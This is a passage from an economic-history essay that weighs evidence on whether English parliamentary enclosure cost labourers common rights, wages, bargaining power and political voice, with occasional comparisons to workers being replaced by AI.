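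Estlund (2023), a law review article, argues that American workers have lost power in the labour market partly because employers are increasingly able to replace them, with machines or by other means. It considers remedies including job security laws and codetermination, which gives employees a say in running the company. In the model, a law that makes replacement more expensive reduces the employer's fallback, much as compensation in Baker and Conning's model made it more expensive for landlords to remove tenants.

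In Baker and Conning's race to enclose, lower wages made further enclosure more attractive, because landowners who had enclosed still hired labourers. Lower wages have the opposite effect on automation, because the employer saves less by replacing someone. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) takes this stabilising effect from earlier work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, but points out that it offers workers little comfort, since they may keep their jobs at wages close to the cost of the AI that could replace them.

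## Whether labourers had common rights to lose

The labourer in the bargaining example lost his cow at enclosure. If most real labourers never kept a cow on the common, enclosure can't have weakened them in this way. Historians have counted common rights village by village to find out how many labourers had them. Much of the apparent contradiction between their results comes from counting different people and different uses of the land.

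### Small farmers in Northamptonshire

The historian Jeanette Neeson made the main case for widespread access to the commons, using evidence from Northamptonshire, where about two-thirds of parishes had an enclosure Act. According to her doctoral thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, everyone who farmed open-field land could graze animals on the common, however small the holding, and so could the occupiers of some cottages. In *The question of value*, Neeson (1993) quotes an observer who thought that without the commons, small farms would be "all at one stroke levelled to the ground".

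In many parishes, about two-thirds of these commoners sold land or gave up a rented holding around the time of enclosure. Half as many did so in neighbouring open-field parishes during the same years, so perhaps a third would have sold or left anyway. Newcomers bought some of the land, so the lasting fall in numbers was smaller. The 21 per cent fall in small landowners that Heldring and colleagues cite comes from Neeson, who found no such fall in unenclosed parishes. *Enclosure stories* (McDonagh and Daniels, 2012) reports another of Neeson's estimates, that enclosure dispossessed 49 per cent of people with land in the county. Many original holdings also shrank, according to *Neeson's commoners* (History of Public Space, 2019), a historian's account of Neeson's book.

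Evidence from other counties is similar. In Buckinghamshire, Turner found that 30 to 50 per cent of landowners sold within two or three years of enclosure, whereas fewer than 20 per cent normally sold in a decade. J. M. Martin's work on Warwickshire, which Neeson (1993) discusses in *Decline and disappearance*, found both rapid selling and a lasting fall in the number of small owners.

Turner explains why it was misleading for Chambers to claim that the number of small owners rose after enclosure. A cottager with a common right didn't count as a landowner before enclosure, but once a tiny plot replaced the right, the same cottager appeared in the records as a new owner, often just before selling the plot.

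Comparing land tax records from enclosed and open parishes gives good evidence that enclosure hurt small farmers. Some of these farmers already worked for wages part of the time, and many who sold their land had to work for wages afterwards. But the records list people who owned or occupied land, so they can't show what landless labourers had to lose.

### Labourers' grazing rights in the Midlands

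Legal grazing rights came either with open-field land or with particular houses, known as common-right cottages. To find out whether labourers held these rights, Leigh Shaw-Taylor, a historian at Cambridge, listed the owners and tenants of both kinds of property in several villages and then identified each person's occupation.

At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, 53 houses each came with a right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the men in the village, but they owned only one or two of these houses and made up 13 to 18 per cent of the tenants, fewer than ten people. Farmers rented 69 per cent of the houses, and some held as many as five. Only one labourer had any land, a quarter of an acre with no grazing right. More than 80 per cent of labouring households therefore had no legal access to the common.

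Shaw-Taylor's *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) covers ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and finds that most labourers there had no common rights before enclosure. His *Who had access to common land?* (2025) puts the share without access at 85 per cent at the end of the eighteenth century. Village craftsmen and traders were more likely than labourers to have a common-right cottage, but most of them did not have one either.

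Population growth probably explains part of this. The right belonged to particular old houses, so a family in a newly built cottage would not have had it. The number of farmers renting these houses fits the Earl of Winchilsea's complaint that farmers were taking over cottagers' land. Some labourers may therefore have lost their grazing before any enclosure Act.

Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, reach a similar conclusion for the whole country. From a sample of charity-owned land, they estimate that only 27 per cent of England was common land in 1600. Most of it had stints, which excluded people without a formal right. Open waste, which landless people could use, covered just 4 per cent of England, an average of about 85 acres per parish, and most of it was poor land. Charity land may not be typical, especially of moors and fens, but open waste could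 have supported most labourers' cows only if the estimate were far too low.

### Use without a legal right

Lists of legal rights can miss people who used the common by custom. Chambers, quoted in Humphries's *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990), wrote that because cottage labourers had no property rights, "they do not appear in the enclosure award or land tax returns". Shaw-Taylor's method identifies tenants missing from those records, but it still starts from houses and land with legal rights. *Custom and Law* (2022), a history of how common land began, explains that the law on commons itself grew out of custom and differed from place to place.

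A labourer without a common right might have rented one. Neeson found that the right to graze a cow could cost between two and eight shillings a year, at most a little over a week's pay. Humphries also found markets in common rights and used the prices to value the rights. But a cow cost about £10, more than half of what a labourer earned in a year, so cheap grazing alone would not have let many families keep one.

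Grazing a cow without a right was harder. Villages fined people between three and fifteen shillings for putting out too many animals, and some required owners to brand their livestock. Neeson's thesis uses such rules to show that villagers managed the commons well and describes enforcement as apparently effective. This supports Shaw-Taylor's conclusion about landless labourers, because villagers who checked farmers' cows would probably have noticed a labourer's cow too. Some single cows must have escaped the records, but it is unlikely that most labourers kept one illegally.

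Fuel was easier to get. Neeson found that landless people in Northamptonshire gathered wood, furze and much else in the royal forests, in fen parishes and wherever there was a large waste. But few places in the county had much waste. John Norden wrote in 1610 that no other shire had so little (cited in Neeson 1993, *Introduction*). Access was much wider in parts of the north. Humphries cites June Sheppard's finding that every established household in the Yorkshire townships she studied could use the wastes. We can't tell from Shaw-Taylor's ten settlements what access labourers had in those northern areas.

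People did not need a common-right cottage to glean either, that is, to gather grain left in the fields after harvest. Humphries cites research suggesting that a hard-working family could glean enough for its bread through the winter. In 1788 the Court of Common Pleas ruled that people had no general legal right to glean, but many went on doing so. Gleaning could survive enclosure if farmers still grew corn and let people in. It ended where farmers turned the fields to grass, as many in the Midlands did.

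### What a cow was worth

Some eighteenth-century writers thought a cow was worth up to half a labourer's yearly wage, and modern historians, including Humphries, have used similar figures. Tan (2002), in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, argues that these figures are too high because a cow gives no milk unless she has calved. Across nine estimates from the time, a cow that calved brought in about £9.30 a year from milk, the calf and manure. Winter hay and the right to graze cost £3.75, leaving a profit of £5.55. Tan assumes that only two cows in three calved each year, which reduces the average profit to £2.48, nearly seven weeks' wages or 14 per cent of a labourer's yearly income.

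The profit depends heavily on the calving rate, for which there is little evidence. On two Cheshire dairy farms in the 1750s and 1760s, 80 and 90 per cent of cows calved. At those rates, Tan's calculation would give a profit of roughly £3.70 to £4.60, between a fifth and a quarter of a labourer's income. A family with one cow may have done worse than a specialised dairy farm, so the true figure could lie anywhere between these estimates. Even the lowest would have covered a few weeks without work, though not a whole year.

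A cow looks more valuable when compared with a woman's earnings. Humphries argues that women and children did most of the work on the commons, so losing common rights made whole families more dependent on wages and on whoever earned them. Women in four south-eastern counties earned about £5 to £8 a year between 1801 and 1815, according to Snell's figures, which Humphries cites. Even on Tan's low estimate, a cow brought in a third to a half of that amount.

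The cow also let women and girls refuse to work for other people. Joseph Plymley, who reported on farming in Shropshire, complained that cottagers kept a daughter at home to milk the cow when she could have been a servant. Studies of men's wages alone would not measure the loss of this choice.

How a family fed its cow also affected its bargaining power. In 1797 Robert Barclay urged farmers to sell hay to their labourers because a man who depended on a farmer for hay would "keep more closely by his work". If the farmer could stop selling hay to a man he had dismissed, a labourer with a cow would have more to lose by being dismissed. But the farmer could not by himself stop a family from grazing its cow on the common.

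### How commissioners treated each claim

Enclosure commissioners compensated people for property, so the allotment for a common-right cottage went to its owner. At Weston Turville, nearly all the labourers with grazing rights were tenants. Their landlords would have received the new plots, and a tenant would have had to rent the land to benefit from it.

| What the household relied on | What it usually received |
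|---|---|
| Its own land in the open fields | A consolidated plot, minus its share of the costs and sometimes land given up for tithes |
| A common-right cottage it owned | A small plot, with a share of the costs |
| A common-right cottage it rented | Nothing, because the landlord received the plot |
| Grazing or fuel by custom | Usually nothing, though a few Acts set land aside for the poor |
| Gleaning | No land, but farmers might still allow it |

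Martin found that commissioners in Warwickshire became less generous to the village poor. Across England, most owners whose common rights the commissioners accepted received no more than two or three acres, and many received less than one. An anonymous letter to the Bishop of Lincoln in 1796 complained that a poor man's allotment was "by no means a compensation for his loss".

A small plot could be worth less than the common right it replaced, because keeping a cow took about three acres of pasture and meadow and the use of a bull. In open-field villages, local rules often required a large landowner to provide a bull for everyone's cows. At Raunds, the village court charged one man with demanding payment for a bull he was supposed to supply free.

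After enclosure, small owners had to hire a bull. Tan puts the cost at nearly 11 shillings a visit and estimates that a cow's chance of calving fell from two-thirds to a half, because a single visit could easily miss the few days when the cow was fertile. The expected profit from a cow fell from £2.48 to £1.17, even for a family with enough grass. Arthur Young found cottagers at Baldon in Oxfordshire who still had their two, three or four acres after enclosure but no longer kept cows.

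Tan also calculates how much land would have made up for the lost cow. On heavy arable soil, enclosure raised a farmer's profit by about £0.51 an acre, so someone who gave up a cow worth £2.48 needed nearly five acres to break even. On light arable soil, the gain was £0.10 an acre, and the farmer needed about 25 acres. Figures for pasture in Rutland and Huntingdonshire show no gain, so no amount of land would have been enough.

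These acreages apply to people who already had land before enclosure, because they are based only on the increase in profit. A cottager who received land for the first time gained the whole rent. Enclosed pasture rented for about 25 shillings an acre, so two acres would have brought in as much as the cow. But at £12 an acre, enclosing and fencing them would have cost £24, nearly ten years' profit from the cow. This helps to explain why so many cottagers sold their plots. Where a landlord provided a bull cheaply, as some did in Lincolnshire and the North Riding of Yorkshire, many small owners kept their cows.

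### Who lost an outside option, and when

Small farmers who did some wage work lost the most at parliamentary enclosure, and the evidence for their losses is the strongest. Land and grazing had let them live without a full-time employer, and large numbers sold or left within a few years of an Act. A minority of labourers, perhaps 15 per cent in the Midland villages that Shaw-Taylor studied, had common-right cottages, which also gave them a real outside option. Most were tenants, so they usually lost it without compensation.

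Landless families near large wastes, forests and fens could lose fuel and sometimes grazing, though not always at once. Neeson found that some of the old economy survived in newly enclosed parishes near commons that were still open. McDonagh and Daniels found that Northamptonshire parishes kept paying bounties for sparrows, moles and other vermin after enclosure, even at Staverton and Yelvertoft, where Acts covered more than 90 per cent of the land. They think villagers, including children, could still get into the new fields. But the landless now depended more on what Neeson's thesis calls "privileges and benevolence". A family that gathered sticks with a farmer's permission might have had as much fuel as before but more reason not to quarrel with him.

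Most labourers in ordinary Midland villages kept no cow on the common by the time Parliament enclosed it. Some of their ancestors may have lost that grazing much earlier. In Northamptonshire, landowners had wholly or partly enclosed more than a hundred parishes and townships before the main wave of Acts began around 1730. An official inquiry in 1607 found that enclosure there had evicted almost 1,500 people since 1578. Clark and Clark's figures suggest that grazing limits (stints) already kept people without formal rights off most common land by 1600. Other labourers may never have had access, since Shaw-Taylor finds no positive evidence that more of them held common rights in earlier centuries.

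These labourers did not lose their independence when Parliament passed the enclosure Act. The Act could still have harmed them in the way Weitzman's model predicts, by pushing small farmers into wage work, which would have lowered wages unless farms also needed more workers.

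## Whether farm wages fell, and when

Farm labourers' money wages did not fall during either of Parliament's two bursts of enclosure Acts, the first in the 1760s and 1770s and the second during the wars with France. A fall in one of these periods would be expected if enclosure had pushed enough small farmers into wage work to lower pay. A labourer earned about 11 pence a day in the 1750s and nearly 23 pence in the 1810s. But prices rose slightly faster, and historians have long disagreed about what labourers' wages could buy.

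### What a day's pay could buy

The economic historian Gregory Clark (2007), in *The long march of history*, compiled a series of English farm workers' day wages from 1209 to 1869. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, compared these wages with the pay of men on yearly contracts, who usually received food and lodging as well as cash. They measured both incomes in Allen's "respectability" baskets, each of which holds a year's bread, meat, beer, fuel, cloth and other basics for one adult. The last column of the table shows the yearly worker's income divided by the day wage.

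| Decade | Day wage (pence) | Day labourer's income from 250 days' work (baskets) | Yearly worker's income (baskets) | Days a day labourer needed to match the yearly worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750s | 11.0 | 2.38 | 2.34 | 246 |
| 1760s | 11.6 | 2.22 | 2.27 | 257 |
| 1770s | 12.4 | 2.16 | 2.62 | 303 |
| 1780s | 13.3 | 2.37 | 2.89 | 305 |
| 1790s | 15.6 | 2.24 | 2.52 | 282 |
| 1800s | 20.0 | 2.24 | 2.86 | 320 |
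| 1810s | 22.8 | 2.31 | 2.94 | 319 |
| 1820s | 20.1 | 2.64 | 3.62 | 344 |
| 1830s | 20.4 | 2.81 | 3.79 | 338 |
| 1840s | 20.7 | 2.71 | 3.83 | 353 |

Day labourers could buy 9 per cent less in the 1770s than in the 1750s. Their real pay recovered in the 1780s, between the two waves of enclosure Acts, and fell again in the 1790s. This pattern is roughly what Weitzman's model predicts, but expensive food explains it at least as well. Landowners were most eager to enclose when grain prices were high, and high grain prices reduced what wages could buy in both enclosed and open parishes.

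Estimates of how much real wages eventually rose depend mostly on the choice of price index. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the cost of living in towns. Clark found a larger improvement. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen built a new index from the best parts of both and got results much closer to Feinstein's. Allen (2017) describes Feinstein's index as widely accepted, but Allen was not a neutral judge, having already published results that supported Feinstein's.

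*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) compares estimates of real wage growth from 1770 to 1833. Wages across the whole economy rose by 21 per cent in Feinstein's series and 40 per cent in Clark's. Kelly and colleagues, using farm wages, find a rise of 8 per cent with Allen's prices or 13 per cent with Clark's. Clark's series shows little increase until well into the 1810s, and Feinstein's and Allen's show little until the mid or late 1820s, so they disagree mainly about the years after the great bursts of enclosure. None of these series shows real wages collapsing while Parliament was passing the enclosure Acts.

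All of these estimates rest on patchy records. Clark points out in *Farm Wages and Living Standards in the Industrial Revolution* that Bowley's 1898 national series of farm wages filled many gaps before 1824 by interpolation. Clark's own series draws on far more payments, but according to Humphries and Weisdorf, a large share of them were for threshing rather than for a day's work. They also note that day-wage series leave out the hay and corn harvests, when labourers earned most.

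### More days at the same rate

The real income of men on yearly contracts rose by about a quarter between the 1750s and the 1810s, while a day labourer who worked 250 days a year could buy slightly less than before. Humphries and Weisdorf argue that if workers could move freely between the two kinds of job, both must have paid about the same over a year. If so, day labourers must have made up the difference by working more days, around 300 a year in the 1770s compared with 246 in the 1750s.

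If that is right, it may be the best sign in the wage records that labourers were losing independence while their pay held up. If men like the cow-keepers Billingsley complained about later worked another fifty days a year at the same daily rate, a series of daily wages would not change. Humphries and Weisdorf list "shifts in bargaining power" and the loss of alternatives to wage labour only as possible causes of the longer working year, along with larger families and a desire for new consumer goods. They call the choice between these explanations the "key unanswered question".

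The estimate of the working year becomes hard to believe after 1800. A day labourer in the 1820s would have needed 344 days' work to match the pay of a man on a yearly contract, but a year without Sundays has only 313 days, and many labourers could not find work in winter at all. More probably, the men on yearly contracts had become a better-paid minority. The farmer also fed them, which partly protected them from high food prices. The figures rest on few records, with only 29 payments for the 1800s and 20 for the 1840s. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the working year began to lengthen in about 1600, long before most enclosure Acts.

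Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that a couple with three children needed about three and a quarter baskets. A day labourer who worked 250 days did not earn that much in any decade of the table. His family had to make up the rest with extra days of work, the earnings of women and children, a cow, free fuel or parish relief.

### Shorter hirings and idle winters

National wage series are a poor test of how enclosure affected wages, because they mix parishes that had just lost their commons with parishes that had lost them centuries earlier or still had them. A better test would compare wages and days worked over time in parishes with an enclosure Act and similar parishes without one.

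In *Annals of the Labouring Poor* (1985), Snell used settlement examinations, in which magistrates questioned poor people about where they had lived and worked. He argued that yearly hirings were giving way to shorter ones and that winter unemployment grew worse in the arable south and east, partly because of enclosure. But magistrates mostly questioned people who needed relief or seemed likely to need it, so labourers with steady work rarely appear in these records.

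A worker hired by the year got a bed, meals and pay through the winter, whereas a farmer could send a day labourer home whenever there was no work. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that yearly workers made up 46 per cent of wage earners in the late thirteenth century, 23 per cent of the male labour force in 1688 and 16 per cent of hired farm workers in 1871. These figures measure slightly different groups, but they suggest that most of the decline happened before parliamentary enclosure began. Humphries and Weisdorf mention other causes, including the cost of keeping servants in the house and employers' growing wish for privacy.

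Workers sometimes chose day labour from a position of strength. After the Black Death, when workers were scarce, many preferred it because they could press for better terms each time they took a job, and fourteenth-century labour laws were meant to hold them to yearly contracts. Short hirings favour whichever side can more easily find someone else, which in a southern village around 1820 was usually the farmer.

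### Relief that topped up the wage

Under the Old Poor Law, anyone who could not earn enough to live on had a right to relief from their parish. The parish funded this by taxing the occupiers of land and houses, and these ratepayers ran the system through a meeting called the vestry. *Welfare Reform, 1834*, by Clark and Page (2008), describes how relief worked for families whose men had jobs. At Todenham in Gloucestershire, the parish reckoned that a family needed 1s 3d a week for each person plus another 2s 6d for the couple, so a couple with four children needed 10s. If the man earned less, the parish paid the difference.

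At Stradbroke in Suffolk, farm workers earned 8 shillings a week, but the parish relief scale entitled a family with three children to 12s 3d, so the parish provided more than a third of that family's income. If a farmer had cut the wage to 7 shillings, the parish would have owed another shilling and the family would have had the same income. In 81 of 261 rural parishes that answered an official survey in 1832–3, the scale for a family with three young children was at least as high as the ordinary wage outside harvest. In these parishes, a wage cut could have left many families' incomes unchanged.

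About 9 per cent of the population received poor relief at some point in each year from 1813 to 1815, and in the rural south at least 13 per cent did. In Ardleigh in Essex, which spent more on relief than most parishes, 28 per cent of people lived in families that regularly received it in 1823. More than a fifth of men there aged 15 to 59 received unemployment pay at some point in 1821.

It is harder to tell whether relief made labourers more dependent on farmers. The overseers who decided who qualified for relief were ratepayers, and many were farmers, like those who had cut relief at Merton. Parishes also reportedly pressed employers to hire married men first, because a family without a wage cost ratepayers more. A single man could therefore lose work to a man with children, even if he did his job well.

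A labourer who was refused relief could appeal to the magistrates, who could overrule the parish. Ardleigh's accounts for 1795 record five shillings for John Lilly "on complaint by order". The overseer of Wellesbourne Mountford in Warwickshire complained that magistrates ordered 2 shillings a head for every family, so that "character is not considered". This helped families, because they could not lose the money by displeasing a farmer. In Stradbroke, a father of three who lost his job would have lost very little income if the parish honoured its scale, so his cost of dismissal in the bargaining model would have been close to zero.

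So the effect of relief on bargaining power depended on whether magistrates or farmers had the final say. In 1834 Parliament removed much of this protection. Able-bodied people who wanted relief now had to enter a workhouse, which officials deliberately made dull and confining. The new rules were not enforced everywhere, but in Clark and Page's sample of parishes that had spent the most, payments fell from £1.07 to £0.68 per head. For labourers who had relied on relief and had never used a common, the 1834 reform probably weakened their outside option more than enclosure did.

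Regional differences also suggest that enclosure Acts were not the main reason for dependence on relief. Clark and Page found that parishes in the south-east paid £0.24 more per head in relief than Midland parishes with similar wages and a similar share of farm workers, when the average payment was £0.80. Yet Parliament had enclosed much of the Midlands and very little of the south-east. Enclosure may still have contributed, because landowners had enclosed much of the south-east in earlier centuries, and labourers there may have depended on wages for generations before relief spending rose.

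### Relief as part of the farmer's contract

George Boyer, in his 1990 history of the Poor Law, gave a different account of why farmers accepted such high spending. Farmers needed many more workers at harvest than in winter. They could keep men on all year, or lay them off in the slack season and let the parish support them until spring. Laying them off was cheaper for farmers whenever other people paid part of the tax that funded relief. In Boyer's account, relief was therefore part of what a labourer received for being available at harvest.

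An earlier paper, *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?* (Clark and Page, 2000), shows how large the saving could be. In some parishes, the owner of the tithe received 25 to 40 per cent of the income from property. He paid poor rates but generally hired no farm workers, so farmers as a group might pay only 60 to 75 per cent of the relief that went to labourers. Top-ups could also cost less than a higher wage. If a farmer employs ten men at 7 shillings a week, and the parish gives another shilling to each of the three who have families, the top-ups cost 3 shillings a week, of which he pays only part. Raising all ten men's pay to 9 shillings, so that the three fathers again gain from working harder, would cost him 20 shillings a week.

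If Boyer is right, winter unemployment and spending on relief are poor measures of lost bargaining power, because a labourer who received less in wages and more from the parish might have had an equally good deal overall. But according to Clark and Page, Boyer's model assumes that each parish has a single farmer who hires labour, that men with jobs get no relief, and that the parish chooses the level of relief. The last two assumptions did not always hold, because the allowances at Todenham went to working men and magistrates often set the level of relief.

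Clark and Page used the reform of 1834 to test whether relief was a subsidy to employers. If it was, farmers would have had to raise wages once relief was cut. Higher wages would have absorbed part of the tax saving, so land rents would have risen by less than a pound for each pound cut from the poor rate. Their preliminary results in 2000 instead suggested that relief had mainly moved income from landowners to the poor, with little loss of efficiency. In 2008 they again found no sign that relief before 1834 had reduced work or investment. These findings count against Boyer's view that landowners gave up little, and against the reformers' belief that relief made labourers idle.

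A parish allowance could maintain a family's income as well as a cow could, but the vestry, the magistrates and eventually Parliament could end it.

### The threshing machine

Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, was the main winter job on arable farms. Labourers did it by hand with flails and earned up to half their winter income from it. A landowner near Canterbury said that his parish, which had no machines, had twenty-three barns where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May. Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early machines were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought more after 1810 as the machines improved. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

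In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the Swing riots, a wave of arson, machine-breaking and attacks on local authorities that spread across 45 counties and was named after the imaginary "Captain Swing". In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had helped cause the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in the Board of Agriculture's county reports. They then matched these to records of more than 3,000 riots between 1830 and 1832.

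Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6 per cent of those without. This doesn't prove that machines caused riots, since farmers may have avoided buying them where labourers were already angry. The agricultural writer James Caird later described an Oxfordshire farmer who had "so many hands thrown upon him" that he had them dig with spades instead of using a plough.

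Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, much as Heldring and colleagues had used the behaviour of MPs. Wheat was the only grain early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers preferred to grow it on lighter soils, so parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines. They also had fewer riots, although they had been no calmer than other parishes before 1830. Using only the differences in machinery predicted by soil, they found that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with an average of 0.3 per parish.

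That number is too large to take literally because the advertisements are incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the data include only about one machine in nine, each recorded machine stands for several others, and the effect of a single machine would be closer to 0.7 of a riot. This correction is rough, but the effect is still large. Soil might also have affected unrest in ways other than through the machines, for example because wheat farms needed many workers at harvest and fewer at other times. The calm before 1830 makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

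The machines also seem to have made winter work scarcer. Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6 per cent where the machines had spread and 5.5 per cent elsewhere. These figures are probably the increase from summer to winter, since the paper's summary figures put average unemployment in 1834 at 12.8 per cent in winter and 6.7 per cent in summer. They found no effect in summer, as we would expect if the machines took away only winter threshing.

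In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the more distant half, perhaps because workers near these centres could leave instead of rioting. The link was much stronger in districts where more common land had been enclosed by 1820 than in districts with little enclosure. This fits the prediction that enclosure would hurt labourers most when demand for their work later fell.

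Caprettini and Voth call both comparisons suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the sample. They have enclosure data only for whole registration districts, not for each parish. Their explanation also assumes that labourers had often kept cows or sheep on the commons, but Shaw-Taylor's village lists contradict this for much of the Midlands. Lost fuel, or competition from small farmers who had sold up, could have produced the same pattern. The comparisons measure riots rather than wages, so they can't show whether farmers in enclosed districts cut pay further.

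### Handloom weavers

Handloom weavers in the cotton industry lost far more pay than farm labourers did. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, a weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, a fall of more than half after allowing for prices. Factory workers in the same industry earned about 120 pence in both years.

Weavers' wages fell after a boom that machines had created. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and between about 1780 and 1800 a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for four days' work. People who had lost their spinning work took up weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. Then power looms began to do the weaving too. This resembles the rise and collapse of wages in Kulveit and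 colleagues' chart.

But weavers' pay fell before machines had replaced many of them. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. The number of handloom weavers still grew, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. E. H. Hunt, an economic historian quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, dates the decisive effect of mechanised weaving to after 1820. Competition among the growing number of weavers must explain a good part of the earlier fall in pay. Acemoglu and Johnson suggest that weavers found it hard to return to farming partly because enclosure had reduced the common land.

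For weavers, the order of events was nearly the reverse of the warning about AI. They worked at home, set their own hours and sold cloth rather than labour. They kept much of this autonomy while their pay collapsed, and tens of thousands accepted very low earnings rather than submit to factory discipline. By the 1830s many were thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, so low pay was also reducing their control over their time. Working without a boss had not given them bargaining power. They first lost the ability to get a good price for their cloth, which lowered their earnings at once.

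### Which came first

Other changes could have made farm labourers more dependent even if Parliament had never passed an enclosure Act. The population was growing at an unprecedented rate, so more men competed for each job. Spinning machines also took away work that many women had done at home. Acemoglu and Johnson's figures cover cotton, but many rural women spun wool, which machines took over somewhat later with similar results for their families. When a wife lost her earnings, the family depended more on her husband's job, even if his wage hadn't changed. Women lost this work during the same decades as the second burst of enclosure, so the effects of the two are very hard to separate.

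War and its aftermath mattered too. The army took men out of the villages and later sent them back. Caprettini and Voth found more riots in 1830 in parishes that had probably sent more men to the wars. After 1815, prices fell quickly. Between the 1810s and the 1820s, day wages fell by 12 per cent and the cost of the basket by 23 per cent, so a labourer with steady work was better off. But losing 31 days of work a year, about five weeks, would have wiped out this gain.

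This evidence is consistent with the claim that labourers lost bargaining power before they lost pay, but it does not show that enclosure was the cause. Real day wages stayed roughly level for sixty years while yearly jobs became rarer and many families came to need parish relief. But much of the shift to day labour came before the enclosure Acts, and relief was highest in a region with few such Acts. The best support for the claim comes from the riots of 1830, where enclosure seems to have made a later shock worse, though that evidence is only a correlation between districts.

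Real day wages for English farm workers as a whole were higher in the 1820s and 1830s than before the great bursts of enclosure, so the stronger claim that dependence eventually leads to a collapse in pay is wrong for them. Workers in the south may have done worse than the national average, since Kelly and colleagues found that northern farm wages pulled ahead of southern ones between 1770 and 1860. But where southern labourers lost income after 1815, much of the loss probably came from weeks without work in winter, which day-wage figures do not include.

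## Whether ordinary people lost political voice

The farm labourers who rioted in 1830 had no vote in parliamentary elections, and very few of their grandfathers had one when Parliament began passing enclosure Acts in large numbers, so enclosure can't have taken the vote from most of these families. Small landowners had more to lose, because some of them could vote for their county's MPs, and any one of them had once been able to stop a whole parish from being enclosed. People without a vote could still petition or riot, and some had a say in running their village. Enclosure might have weakened these forms of political voice.

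### Who had a say in an enclosure bill

An enclosure bill began with the landowners who wanted it. Their lawyer usually wrote a draft before the public meeting, so anyone who came to object was responding to a plan already written. Labourers who used the common only by custom did not appear on the list of owners' views sent to Parliament with the petition.

A committee of local MPs examined the bill. It could call witnesses and demand changes, and it had to hear counter-petitions from people who thought the bill would harm them. This was the best chance for people with little or no land to speak, and the cottagers of Raunds petitioned without success in 1797. The whole House of Commons then voted, usually as the committee recommended. Heldring and colleagues cite a description of routine nineteenth-century business in which a few members gathered around the Speaker's chair while the rest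 chatted. The bill then needed approval from the House of Lords and the king.

Once the commissioners were at work, people could appeal against their decisions to the county magistrates or the Court of Chancery. But they could dispute only who got what, because Parliament had already decided that the parish would enclose. The commissioners finally posted their Award on the church door and had it read aloud.

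S. J. Thompson's *Parliamentary Enclosure, Property, Population, and the Decline of Classical Republicanism* (2008) reports that Parliament passed 1,916 of landowners' enclosure bills between 1760 and 1800, while 566 failed. The failure rate was 23 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for other bills. Counter-petitions sometimes blocked a bill, but many bills failed because they broke procedural rules, so we can't count all 566 as victories for opponents.

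Most historians now think there was little corruption in parliamentary enclosure. Parliament and the commissioners generally followed the rules, which gave people influence in proportion to the value of their land.

### How small owners lost their veto

Before Parliament took over, landowners who had agreed to enclose often asked the Court of Chancery to enforce the agreement, but the court generally could not bind an owner who had never agreed. Tennyson (2013), in *From Unanimity to Proportionality*, cites a partial exception from 1687. The court held that a husband's consent did not bind his widow, but it stopped her from challenging the enclosure because her estate had gained from it.

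Parliament at first followed Chancery and expected everyone with a property interest to consent, but it then began to make exceptions. In 1738 it passed an Act for Ashenden in Buckinghamshire that named the owners who had not joined the agreement. They included a married couple with a quarter share in a holding of no more than twenty acres. In 1751 a much larger group of nineteen people opposed a bill for Staverton in Northamptonshire. They said they held a quarter of the field and had common rights over all of it, and they objected mainly that they had not consented.

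According to Legal History Blog's *Tennyson on Legal Precedents of the Parliamentary Enclosure Movement* (2010), by 1750 an enclosure bill could pass with the consent of owners holding 80 per cent of the affected property. Later accounts usually give three-quarters or four-fifths by value. Parliament set no official figure until 1836, when a general Act specified two-thirds. Before then, some parishes had enclosed with the consent of less than three-quarters.

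In a hypothetical parish, the land is worth £1,000 a year. Three large owners each hold land worth £250 a year, and 25 small owners each hold land worth £10 a year. Another 60 households own no land.

| Consent required | Smallest group that could get a bill through, if all three large owners want it | Could the small owners stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every owner | All 28 owners | Yes, any one of them could |
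| Four-fifths by value | The three large owners and five small ones | Yes, if at least 21 of the 25 refused |
| Three-quarters by value | The three large owners | No |
| Two-thirds by value | The three large owners | No |

Under the three-quarters rule, three people could enclose the parish against the wishes of the other 25 owners. The 60 landless households had no formal say under any of the rules, so the change took nothing from them directly. But they may have lost some protection, because a small owner who kept a cow on the common could previously have blocked an enclosure that would also have deprived his neighbours of fuel.

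Land ownership in real parishes was often less concentrated. The three families at Barton-upon-Humber held 63 per cent of the land after enclosure. If they had held a similar share by value beforehand, they would have needed support from some of their neighbours to enclose.

A veto also helped owners who were willing to enclose, since they could ask for something in return. *The Rise of Property and the Death of the Moral Economy* (Martel, 2023) reports, for example, that in 1793 the Crown's surveyor general wanted to enclose some waste land in Great Windsor Park and offered the parishioners of Winkfield a new brick bridge if they agreed. Once a few large owners could meet the threshold alone, they no longer had to make such offers to their neighbours.

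Small owners therefore lost their veto because Parliament changed its practice, and this happened before most of the enclosure Acts.

### The vote for Parliament

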